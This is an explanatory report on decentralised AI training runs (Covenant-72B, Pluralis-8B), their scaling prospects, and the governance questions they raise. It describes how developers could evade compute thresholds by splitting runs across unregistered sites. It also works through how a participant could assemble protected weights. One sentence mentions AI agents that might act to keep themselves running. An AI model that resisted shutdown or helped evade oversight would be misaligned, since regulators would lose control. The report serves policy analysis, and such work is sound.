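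Covenant AI separately trained the model further on conversations. The resulting chat version scored 26.3% on a test of competition maths, compared with 19.1% for K2's chat version and 10.7% for Llama 2's. It came last of the three on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with 55.0%. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models also differ in training text and methods, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of training over the internet.

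### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI ran Gauntlet on Bittensor, the blockchain network that also hosts the inference service Chutes. Bittensor recorded who was taking part and provided the tokens used to pay them, and Covenant AI could recruit people with GPUs from among its users. In April 2026, a month after releasing the model, Covenant AI left the network and made accusations that Bittensor's founder denied.

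People could still use Covenant-72B after the break because the company had already published the weights under a licence that lets people use them freely. The break would have been much more disruptive to a run still in progress, because the organisers would have needed another way to pay participants, many of whom were there for Bittensor's tokens.

### Pluralis-8B: a model in seven pieces

Pluralis Research used pipeline parallelism, in which each node holds only some of the model's layers, so that people with a single GPU could take part. In an earlier run, Node-0, it trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Connections failed constantly. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that some nodes averaged their gradients with only a tenth of the nodes they should have reached. New nodes also slowed the whole run, because the software gave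 them work first to measure their speed. Pluralis fixed this by putting them at the back of the queue.

The next model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion weights. Its training run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and used 500 billion tokens. Pluralis divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages and ran many copies of each stage.

| Stage | Layers | Pluralis's nodes | Outside nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
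| First | 6 | 8 | none |
| Each of the five middle stages | 4 | 4 | about 12 |
| Last | 6 | 16 | none |

Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, moved the data between nodes. A trainer sent a piece of text to a node in the first stage, received the result, sent it to a node in the second stage, and so on through the last stage. For the backward pass, it went through the same nodes in reverse order. Faster nodes got more work, and trainers skipped any node that stopped responding. About 745 trainers ran at once to keep the GPUs supplied with work.

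For every token, each stage passes on 5,120 numbers. With 4,096 tokens and 32 bits per number, that comes to 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds on a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis reduced this a hundredfold with a design called a subspace network. If all the houses in a town are on one straight road, you can give a house's position as a distance along the road instead of two map coordinates, provided the other person knows where the road is. Pluralis-8B's layers can only produce results in a small "subspace" that works like the road, so about 51 numbers are enough to specify all 5,120. If $x$ is the full list and $f$ is a part that both sides can look up from the text, the sender calculates

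$$c = (x - f)\,U$$

and the receiver recovers

$$x = f + c\,U^{\top}$$

where $U$ is a table that every node has. Nothing is lost apart from small rounding errors, and the transfer takes about 0.03 seconds. The price is a less flexible model. Without the restriction, the same design would have had about 12 billion weights. Snewin says that Pluralis's research found such models about as good as ordinary ones at a size of 8 billion weights.

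### Keeping the copies together

The copies of a stage drift apart because each node trains on different text. Every 20 steps, the nodes in a stage therefore averaged 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time, so it took 400 steps to cover them all. Training continued in the background, so a node's weights had changed by the time an average arrived. To keep its latest progress, the node added only the difference between the average and its old value. For example, if it had submitted 1.00, the average was 0.96 and its own value had since fallen to 0.98, the new value would be

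$$0.98 + (0.96 - 1.00) = 0.94$$

The drift also explains why the backward pass had to return to the nodes that ran the forward pass. In a test with a 1-billion-weight model, sending it to any available copy clearly slowed learning, because the gradients no longer matched the weights used in the forward pass.

A new node first downloaded the weights for its stage, which were usually out of date by the time the download finished. For the next 400 steps it only received averages. For another 100 it also processed text, but its changes didn't yet count. Each step took about 50 seconds, so catching up took roughly seven hours. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures, including repeat visits. With about 61 outside nodes connected at any time, the average stay works out at about three days, so nodes spent around a tenth of their time catching up.

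This turnover did little harm to the model. Around step 40,000, many nodes left at once and the error rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. For comparison, Pluralis trained the same model on a reliable cluster for the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and the error was only slightly lower. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not of the compression. In separate tests with the 1-billion-weight model, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed the averaging.

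### Who took part, and how efficient it was

Pluralis let about 60 of the 330 contributor nodes connect at a time, partly because more copies of a stage are harder to keep in sync. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and Pluralis admitted 208 of them at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

To join, a node needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Pluralis accepted only consumer and workstation GPUs and one data-centre model, the L40S. More than half the nodes had a gaming GPU, an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. But the median node had 504 gigabytes of system memory, while a gaming computer seldom has more than 64. Many nodes were therefore probably servers, and some of their operators may have rented them.

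Together the machines processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Avraham and colleagues divide this by the GPUs' combined manufacturer-rated speed to get 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of capacity, which is 63% of what they report for Llama 3.1 8B on a cluster of H100s. The GPUs in the middle stages were busy less than half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare nodes there in case others left. This measure leaves out cost. Idle GPUs that are already paid for could be a bargain at 63% of the cluster's efficiency, but someone renting GPUs would need them to be much cheaper than a cluster.

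Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Its nodes in the first and last stages had 30% of the total capacity. If its 20 nodes in the middle stages were equally fast, the company provided more than half of the total.

### Does anyone hold the whole model?

Avraham and colleagues' claim that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" of a model trained this way is true of the outside participants, who could join only the middle stages and never received the first or last one. But Pluralis had nodes in all seven stages and stored a copy of every stage every 500 steps, so it could have put the whole model together at any time.

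The company wants to keep the weights from participants so that the network can charge for using the model and share the income with the people who trained it. If every participant could copy the model, anyone could offer it for less. Once outsiders can join every stage, protecting the weights also requires a defence such as Unextractable Protocol Models, in which the nodes regularly change their weights so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together.

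Long and colleagues proposed the method before the Pluralis-8B run, and Avraham and colleagues describe it as an extension of their system. Using it in that run would have required a different optimiser, because Pluralis-8B used AdamW, which keeps separate statistics for each weight, and the method's changes mix the weights together. Long and colleagues trained small models with an optimiser called Muon, and the changes didn't affect how well the models learned. They ran all their experiments on a single machine that simulated a network.

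The method can't protect against someone who has a node in every stage at the same moment, because those pieces do fit together. Suppose that a network assigns newcomers to seven stages at random, and that one person enters seven nodes under different names. The chance that they all end up in different stages is

$$\frac{7!}{7^7} = \frac{5{,}040}{823{,}543} \approx 0.6\%$$

so the person would succeed after about 160 attempts on average. A model with many more stages would be much safer. Otherwise the network needs to know which nodes belong to the same person, and that is hard if anyone can join without proving who they are.

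Long and colleagues also warn that nobody could inspect or disable the weights of such a model. This would prevent safety tests of the weights and could help people run a harmful AI service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use.

### What stayed central

The table compares the four runs. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the formula of six operations per weight per token, and the figure for Pluralis-8B is the company's own measurement. The formula doesn't suit INTELLECT-2 because most of its computing was inference.

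| | INTELLECT-2 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens of training text | mostly its own answers | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| FLOP | – | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Participants | 18 named contributors | – | at least 70 peers, up to 20 per round | 330 outside nodes, about 60 at once |
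| Who could join | anyone, to write answers | approved participants | anyone with eight B200s | anyone with an accepted GPU who passed the checks |
| Result | small gains over QwQ-32B, possibly chance | no better than guessing on MMLU | 67.1% on MMLU, near Llama 2 70B | slightly higher error than on a reliable cluster |

All three open runs kept important parts under central control. In INTELLECT-2, the company's trusted machines did all the training. In Covenant-72B, the validator chose whose work counted. Its peers exchanged their changes to the model through Cloudflare R2, a commercial storage service, rather than connecting to each other directly. This avoided problems with home firewalls and made the changes easy for the validator to examine, but Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts. The organisers could probably have moved to another storage company, since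 the peers only needed a place to exchange files.

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Only Pluralis's nodes calculated the averages, because an unreliable node doing so could have spoiled them for the rest of its stage. The Authorizer assigned each new node to a stage and gave it a signed credential that other nodes could check without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could expel a node by not renewing its credential.

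The Authorizer was also the main defence against cheating. It checked that each newcomer was running an unmodified copy of the software, whereas Gauntlet checks the work itself. Snewin calls the similar check in Node-0 "a weak form of verification" and says it should eventually be replaced by checks on the results. Someone who controls a machine may be able to make altered software look genuine, and in Pluralis-8B that person's changes would have gone into the average.

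Staff at both companies also made some decisions by hand during training. When fewer peers than expected joined Covenant-72B, the team rewrote its schedule for reducing the size of the training steps. Later, when the model stopped improving, the team reduced $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.65, and progress resumed. Pluralis engineers watched for stages that were falling behind and decided against adding nodes to the slowest one, because more copies would have drifted further apart.

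## How large decentralised training could become

Training Covenant-72B took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The largest runs in data centres use at least a thousand times as much. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall had recently grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

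The calculation is easy to repeat. If decentralised runs grow by a factor $g_d$ each year and the largest runs by $g_f$, a gap of size $G$ closes after

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln (g_d/g_f)}$$

years. With $G = 1{,}000$ and growth of 20-fold and 5-fold, the answer is 5.0 years. A gap of about 2,000 would give five and a half, so Epoch AI probably rounded the gap. The growth rate is less certain. Epoch AI derives it from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which works out at 20-fold a year over four and a half years but only about 14-fold over five.

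| Growth of decentralised runs per year | Starting gap | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 20-fold | 2,000 | 5.5 |
| 14-fold | 1,000 | 6.7 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 5-fold | 1,000 | never |

The early growth was also unusually easy. A run 600,000 times smaller than the largest decentralised ones takes at most about $10^{18}$ FLOP, which a single GPU running at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s finishes in under three hours. Growth then got a one-time boost when companies with investors and data-centre GPUs entered the field.

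The trend for the largest runs may not last either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Five more years of 5-fold annual growth would bring the largest runs to $1.6 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. According to the same article, 10 gigawatts of 2025 hardware could do $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 100 days, so doing the larger run in the same time would need more than 300 gigawatts. Better chips would reduce the power needed, but probably not enough to keep both trends going until they meet.

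Moving data becomes a problem inside data centres too. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that three-month runs beyond $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP would leave much of the hardware idle, although larger batches might raise that limit to $3 \times 10^{30}$. If the largest runs stopped growing for this reason, decentralised ones could catch up sooner.

### Covenant-72B and the trend

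Covenant-72B was well below the trend of 20-fold growth a year. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect finished in November 2024, took $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Covenant-72B came out 16 months later and took eight times as much, which is growth of 4.8-fold a year. The trend would have produced a run of about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by then. At 4.8-fold a year, decentralised training would never catch up with centralised training. But this comparison rests on only two runs, and a single run of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the end of 2026 would restore the trend.

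Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation as training Covenant-72B, but Grok 4 was eight months old when Covenant-72B appeared. If the largest training runs kept growing 5-fold a year, the largest by then used about 3,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. This figure is rough because AI companies seldom publish how much computation they use.

Epoch AI thinks slow connections needn't prevent much larger runs. INTELLECT-1 sent eight bits for every entry of its pseudo-gradients. Sending four bits for only a quarter of the entries would reduce the traffic eightfold, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so that run would take 64 times as much computation. Sending data while the GPUs compute could allow another fourfold increase, bringing the total to about $1.5 \times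 10^{25}$ FLOP.

Covenant-72B supports part of this argument. It had seven times as many weights as INTELLECT-1 and used much heavier compression. But Covenant AI trained it on only slightly more text, so training took eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. Using seven times as much text would have raised that to about fifty times, which would have required many more machines or a much longer run.

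### Where the computing power could come from

Epoch AI uses earlier projects to estimate how many machines a decentralised run might attract. It puts Folding@home's peak speed at $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Over 100 days, that gives

$$2.43 \times 10^{18} \times 100 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about 44 times as much as Covenant-72B and a twenty-fourth as much as Grok 4.

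This may be too optimistic. Zimmerman and colleagues put Folding@home's peak at less than half that speed, and the peak came early in a pandemic, when people had an unusually strong reason to take part. The calculation also assumes that every device computes at full speed for 100 days, whereas Epoch AI assumes 30% efficiency even for data centres. Most of Folding@home's devices lacked the memory and fast connections needed to train a large model together.

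In another respect the estimate is too low, because hardware has improved. Nvidia rates an H100 at about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so around 2,400 of them would in theory match Folding@home's million devices. A network could reach that speed with far fewer participants if they had expensive GPUs.

Bitcoin gives a much higher figure. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion by multiplying the network's speed by one mining company's stated installation cost per unit of speed. The same money would pay for an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could do a training run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

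However, nobody could turn the mining machines into that site, because their chips can't run AI. The $30 billion shows how much people will spend on hardware for a decentralised network if it pays them well enough. At the price in late November 2026, Bitcoin's miners were receiving new coins worth about $9.5 billion a year. The computing market Akash earned about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025. A training network would need a source of income comparable to Bitcoin's, as well as faster connections between its machines than Bitcoin's miners need.

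Epoch AI also estimates that the AI chips already in use are equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest single site has the equivalent of about 300,000, so a network that attracted 2% of the world's AI chips would match it. By comparison, Covenant-72B used about 160 GPUs at a time. Many chips probably sit idle at times, but most belong to companies that have other uses for them and little reason to lend them to strangers.

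From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold, and that fast growth could last three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase would take only 2.8 years. If the largest runs keep growing 5-fold a year, in five years they will be about 500 times larger than even the Bitcoin-sized run. To catch up with them on Epoch AI's schedule, decentralised training would need much better chips or far more hardware than any decentralised network has attracted so far.

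### What each extra node costs

In a run with more nodes, each operation also improves the model less. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* for DiLoCo, a method in which the nodes train separate copies of a model and occasionally merge them. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights on one, two, four and eight nodes. They set the total amount of text by model size alone and searched for the best settings in each case.

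With eight nodes, the increase in error over ordinary data parallelism was smaller for larger models, at 3.9% for the smallest and 1.1% for the one with 2.4 billion weights. Charles and colleagues also trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, but on no more than four nodes. With two nodes, these models' error was slightly lower than with data parallelism, and with four it was 0.2 to 0.3% higher.

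A difference of 1% matters more than it seems, because a model's error falls very slowly as developers add computation. Charles and colleagues fitted this formula to the error $L$ of a model with $N$ weights on $M$ nodes:

$$L \approx 19.2 \, N^{-0.0985} M^{0.0116}$$

To keep the error the same as the number of nodes $M$ grows, $N$ has to grow in proportion to $M^{0.0116/0.0985}$, or about $M^{0.118}$. The amount of text grows in proportion to $N$, so computation grows with $N^2$, and therefore with $M^{0.236}$. Eight nodes then need 1.6 times as much computation as one, and 10,000 nodes need about nine times as much.

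Epoch AI gets slightly lower figures from the same experiments. It estimates that going from one node to eight costs as much as a 1.5-fold cut in computation. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty at 10,000 nodes is

$$1.5^{\,\ln 10{,}000 / \ln 8} \approx 1.5^{4.4} \approx 6$$

Catching up with the largest models in quality, as well as in number of operations, would take 1.3 years longer with a sixfold penalty.

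But 10,000 nodes is 1,250 times the largest number used in these experiments, so the penalty could be very different. Charles and colleagues tried four kinds of formula, and the one above was the worst at predicting results they had held back. The best one, which puts the number of nodes in an exponent, works well up to eight nodes but would give absurdly high errors at 10,000.

The penalty depends on how many copies of the model are in training, and one copy can run on many machines. If 100 machines shared each copy, 10,000 machines would hold 100 copies, and Epoch AI's rule would give a penalty of about 2.5. The drawback is that machines sharing a copy must exchange data over the internet within every training step.

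### The case for decentralised training, and the cost of a data centre

The company Pluralis set out an optimistic view before most of these runs had taken place. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) argues there is "no core technical blocker" to training large models on many people's machines. Long says it was possible in 2024 "in certain configurations", but leaves payment, checking the work and finding training data for later.

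Long argues that home computers can get around the memory problem by each holding only part of a model. One layer of Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes. Training it takes about 14 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per weight, which still fits on a gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes. Long also points out that home computers don't need the cooling systems that account for around 40% of a data centre's operating expenses, and that small sites can use cheap local power, such as gas from landfills. A GPU that spends half its time waiting is also less of a waste if its owner bought it for something else.

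Long considers price secondary, however, because most users will choose the best model. An inefficient network could still win if it trained a larger model than any company could. To show that a network could grow large enough, Long compares the 17 or so gigawatts that Bitcoin drew on average in 2022 with the roughly 0.24 gigawatts that would power the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to have by the end of 2024.

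Electricity is a misleading measure here, because AI hardware costs far more per watt. Bitcoin's $30 billion of equipment works out at less than $2 per watt, while Epoch AI's figures for a 10-gigawatt AI cluster come to about $24. The same $30 billion would therefore buy roughly one gigawatt of AI hardware, and companies already plan larger sites. The developer Crusoe says it designed a 1.8-gigawatt data centre in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts.

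Anyone who could raise $30 billion for a decentralised run could build a data centre instead, and avoid the slow links, the penalty for extra nodes and the need to check strangers' work. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to do this. Decentralised training is more attractive to people who can't afford a data centre, who have idle GPUs, or who want a model that no single company controls. So far, the evidence supports Long's technical argument better than the claim that a network could outgrow the largest companies.

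### Companies that link their own data centres

Large companies have a reason to spread training across several sites, because few places can supply many gigawatts of power. This is distributed training, in which one organisation controls all the machines. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

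In its article on AI's power problem, Epoch AI works through a much larger example, with 10 gigawatts spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion weights using ordinary data parallelism. Each step would take about five seconds, so Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for exchanging gradients. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. At 16 bits per weight and 6 petabits per second, sending the gradient takes

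$$\frac{72 \times 10^{12} \times 16}{6 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.19 \text{ seconds}$$

so the exchange just fits. Each link would be 100 million times as fast as a typical home upload connection. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get enough power for it, because extra sites mean more permits, more complicated software and more links that can fail.

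Google has also developed a method that needs much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the hardware into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model. The software splits the weights into 24 fragments. After every step, each learner sends one fragment to a central program, the syncer, which merges the versions it receives and sends back the result. The syncer needs a fragment from only one learner. It waits briefly for others, then continues without any that are late, so one failure doesn't stop the rest. After a long outage, a learner copies recent weights from a healthy one.

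The Google team simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. With data parallelism, the figure was 58% if training could continue without the failed chips and 27% if it could not. The announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives only the 27% for comparison. Models with 5 billion weights scored about the same on text tests with either method. In smaller models, quality fell slightly when the team used 16 learners.

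The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with data parallelism over the same distances. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large data-parallel run would reserve faster links.

Some of this would be useful in a decentralised run, where machines also come and go. In one test, the team quadrupled the number of learners for part of the run, as if spare machines had become available at night. Training took 38% less time, compared with 20% less for data parallelism. But Google owned all the machines, so the syncer could safely accept whatever they sent. Every learner could also hold the whole model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* doesn't require all nodes to agree exactly after each exchange, so delays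 and failed connections do less harm. Its experiments used models with up to about a billion weights.

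## What decentralised training changes for governments

Governments have mostly tried to oversee AI development through hardware, because the most capable models came from large data centres that few companies could afford. Decentralised training could eventually let people build such models without one. Decentralised training runs so far have been too small to trigger the strictest existing rules, so the debate is mainly about what happens if they grow.

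### Why governments watch computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for regulating AI through computing power. Large clusters use so much electricity that governments can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model. Officials can measure computing power and verify what companies report. A few companies dominate designing AI chips, manufacturing them and making the machines that print their circuits, so a government can influence the whole supply by regulating them.

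Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that only around a dozen companies own data centres that can train the most advanced models. A government that knows these companies and their sites can tell who might train a powerful model before anyone does. If it waits to test the finished model, someone may have released or stolen it by then.

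The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. But a developer can calculate it before training starts, and so knows whether a rule will apply.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or proposal imposes duties on the developer. The table compares the main thresholds with Covenant-72B, which took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. The figures for the two American rules come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for strict international limits on AI.

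| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ | 208 | in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | 208 | enacted in September 2025 |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | 21 | in force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | $10^{24}$ | 2.1 | proposal only |

The EU's rule is the most detailed. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the law presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company training such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The company must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents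 and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model isn't that capable, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold that is. Releasing the weights under an open licence doesn't remove these duties.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The July amendments postponed other parts of the act but left the duties for general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

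These duties apply to whoever makes a model available in the EU under their own name. For Covenant-72B, that would be the company Covenant AI. The Commission also has a lower limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP, above which it normally treats a text-generating model as "general-purpose", and both Covenant-72B and Consilience exceed it. At that level, the provider of a freely licensed model mainly needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The Commission's guidelines include examples of joint projects, but if a model had no organiser, the Commission might struggle to identify anyone to fine.

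California's SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their safety practices and report incidents. It also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million.

The strictest limits are in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor those above $10^{22}$, which 16 H100s would reach in about a week. Any larger group of chips would have to be registered. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed $10^{24}$ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The drafters think it is impossible to stop people using these models, so they would limit further training of them to $10^{23}$ FLOP. The treaty would have required monitoring of the training runs for INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B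 and Pluralis-8B, but would not have banned them.

Decentralised runs could pass a fixed threshold without catching up with the largest companies. Computation grew 4.8-fold a year between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. At that rate, a decentralised run would reach the EU threshold after

$$\frac{\ln 20.8}{\ln 4.8} \approx 1.9 \text{ years}$$

or in early 2028, although two runs are a weak basis for a forecast.

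Thresholds also have a problem unrelated to where training takes place. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from 2024, points out that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare those companies, they miss models that have become more capable for the same amount of computation. Eighteen months after the release of GPT-4, models with 8 billion weights matched it on some important tests. To deal with this, the EU act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, which will probably work only if the Commission can keep up with developers.

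### Four concerns, and the runs so far

Kryś and colleagues worry that low-communication training could spread advanced capabilities, let developers split runs to stay below thresholds, make training harder to detect, and make AI systems harder to shut down. They argue that policymakers often confuse distributed training with decentralised training. Distributed training, which OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, makes the hardware harder to detect but still leaves regulators a company to question, while decentralised training may involve no such company.

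So far, capabilities have spread through models that companies release for download rather than through decentralised training. Covenant-72B was only about as good as Llama 2 70B, a much older model that was already free to download. Anyone who wanted a powerful model without restrictions could download a much better one from a Chinese company's website than any decentralised run had produced.

This could change if those companies stopped releasing their weights, which is when Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would matter most. They also expect it to suit further training of existing models particularly well. INTELLECT-2 was trained this way from an Alibaba model, but hardly improved on it.

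Kryś and colleagues call splitting a training run "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank deposits so that none is large enough for the bank to report. A developer might divide a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees its full size. Providers could detect this if they shared information about their customers, but detection would otherwise be difficult.

None of the published decentralised runs is an example of this, because all were below the legal thresholds for reporting a run, and their organisers announced them. The runs do show that sites with separate owners can together train a model with 72 billion weights. Nobody has shown publicly that the same methods work at $10^{25}$ FLOP over ordinary internet connections.

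The published runs provide little evidence about detection either. Pluralis had a public dashboard, and Covenant AI recruited participants on a public blockchain. An organiser who needs strangers' computers has to advertise, which makes a fully open run a poor choice for anyone who wants secrecy. A single organisation with its own hardware at several sites would be best able to keep a run secret, but that would be distributed rather than decentralised training.

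Satellite images and electricity records probably wouldn't have revealed the training of Covenant-72B even if all its GPUs had been in one building. It used about 160 B200 GPUs at a time, which would have drawn about 320 kilowatts, at roughly a kilowatt each and perhaps as much again for cooling and other equipment. The largest runs use more than 300 times that much power. Detection becomes a real problem only if people can do much larger runs without large sites.

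Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of central control that a true peer-to-peer network would lack: a server that merges the changes from all the nodes, and an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. Every large training run so far has had at least one of them. A court could have ordered Prime Intellect, Covenant AI or Pluralis to stop, which would almost certainly have ended the run, at least until someone else replaced the missing server or organisation.

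A finished model is much harder to withdraw. Covenant AI could not recall Covenant-72B after publishing its weights, but the same is true of every open-weight model, however its developer trained it. Kryś and colleagues think governments still have some control over such models, because running one for many users takes expensive hardware, most of which is in large data centres. A peer-to-peer network for inference would weaken that control. Chutes, for example, already runs open models on many owners' machines, although a company still operates the service. Kryś and colleagues add that the problem is more serious with AI agents, which might act to keep themselves running.

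### How MIRI would close the gap

Rahman simulated a well-funded developer trying to avoid regulation and concluded that the developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold using only sites below the proposed registration limits, though the cost would rise steeply with the size of the run.

This is a projection from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights. Rahman's simulation extends the results to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B did somewhat better than the simulation predicted, which supports the simulation at that size but not at the sizes that matter most to regulators. Rahman also considers the extra cost unattractive to developers today, and expects them to pay it only if regulation seriously hinders them.

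Decentralised methods don't reduce the number of chips that a run needs. Because they are less efficient, they increase it. A government that can no longer rely on spotting large buildings could therefore still count chips, and Rahman's first proposal is a register of who owns them, with compulsory reports whenever a chip changes hands or goes out of use. Ideally, the chips would also confirm their location. A trusted server would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes $t$ seconds, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

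$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow this down. Many chips already in use can't do this, however, so the method would take years to cover most of the world's supply.

The second proposal changes which sites have to register. Earlier proposals counted only a site's computing speed, but its memory also matters because it limits the size of the model the site can train by itself. Rahman would require any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total in 16 H100s, to register. Rahman estimates that a developer trying to stay unregistered would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost about 50% more. Most research workstations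 and single servers would remain exempt.

The memory limit would have affected the published runs very differently. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, with about 1,440 gigabytes of memory in total, so every participant would have had to register. A contributor to Pluralis-8B with a single gaming GPU would have been far below the limit. This kind of registration suits runs that use powerful servers, but would do little about a network of home computers if one ever became large enough to matter.

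Rahman also recommends rewards for whistleblowers. A developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. The proposal is modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and has recovered billions of dollars. Unlike location checks, rewards need no new hardware. They work less well against a foreign government, whose employees may have no safe way to report.

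Finally, inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities this way 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Evidence from one site might lead inspectors to the others. But a training run can continue after losing a few sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting them at the same time. Investigators could also look for unexplained hardware purchases, as they already do in financial crime cases.

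The table gives Rahman's own judgements of how effective these remedies would be.

| Remedy | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

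The measures would reinforce each other. If the memory limit forces a developer to use more sites, more people know about the project and inspectors have more chances to find one of the sites. But nearly all of the measures need laws that don't exist yet, and the treaty also needs rival governments to agree.

### Customer checks and chip-location laws

Some officials have wanted cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in early 2024. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that year, also included customer checks. Both proposals applied only to customers training large models, to avoid burdening small ones. Hyperdimensional expected the Commerce Department to complete its rule eventually, but in 2025 Kryś and colleagues still thought work on customer checks was too slow. It is unclear whether the department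 still intends to finish the rule.

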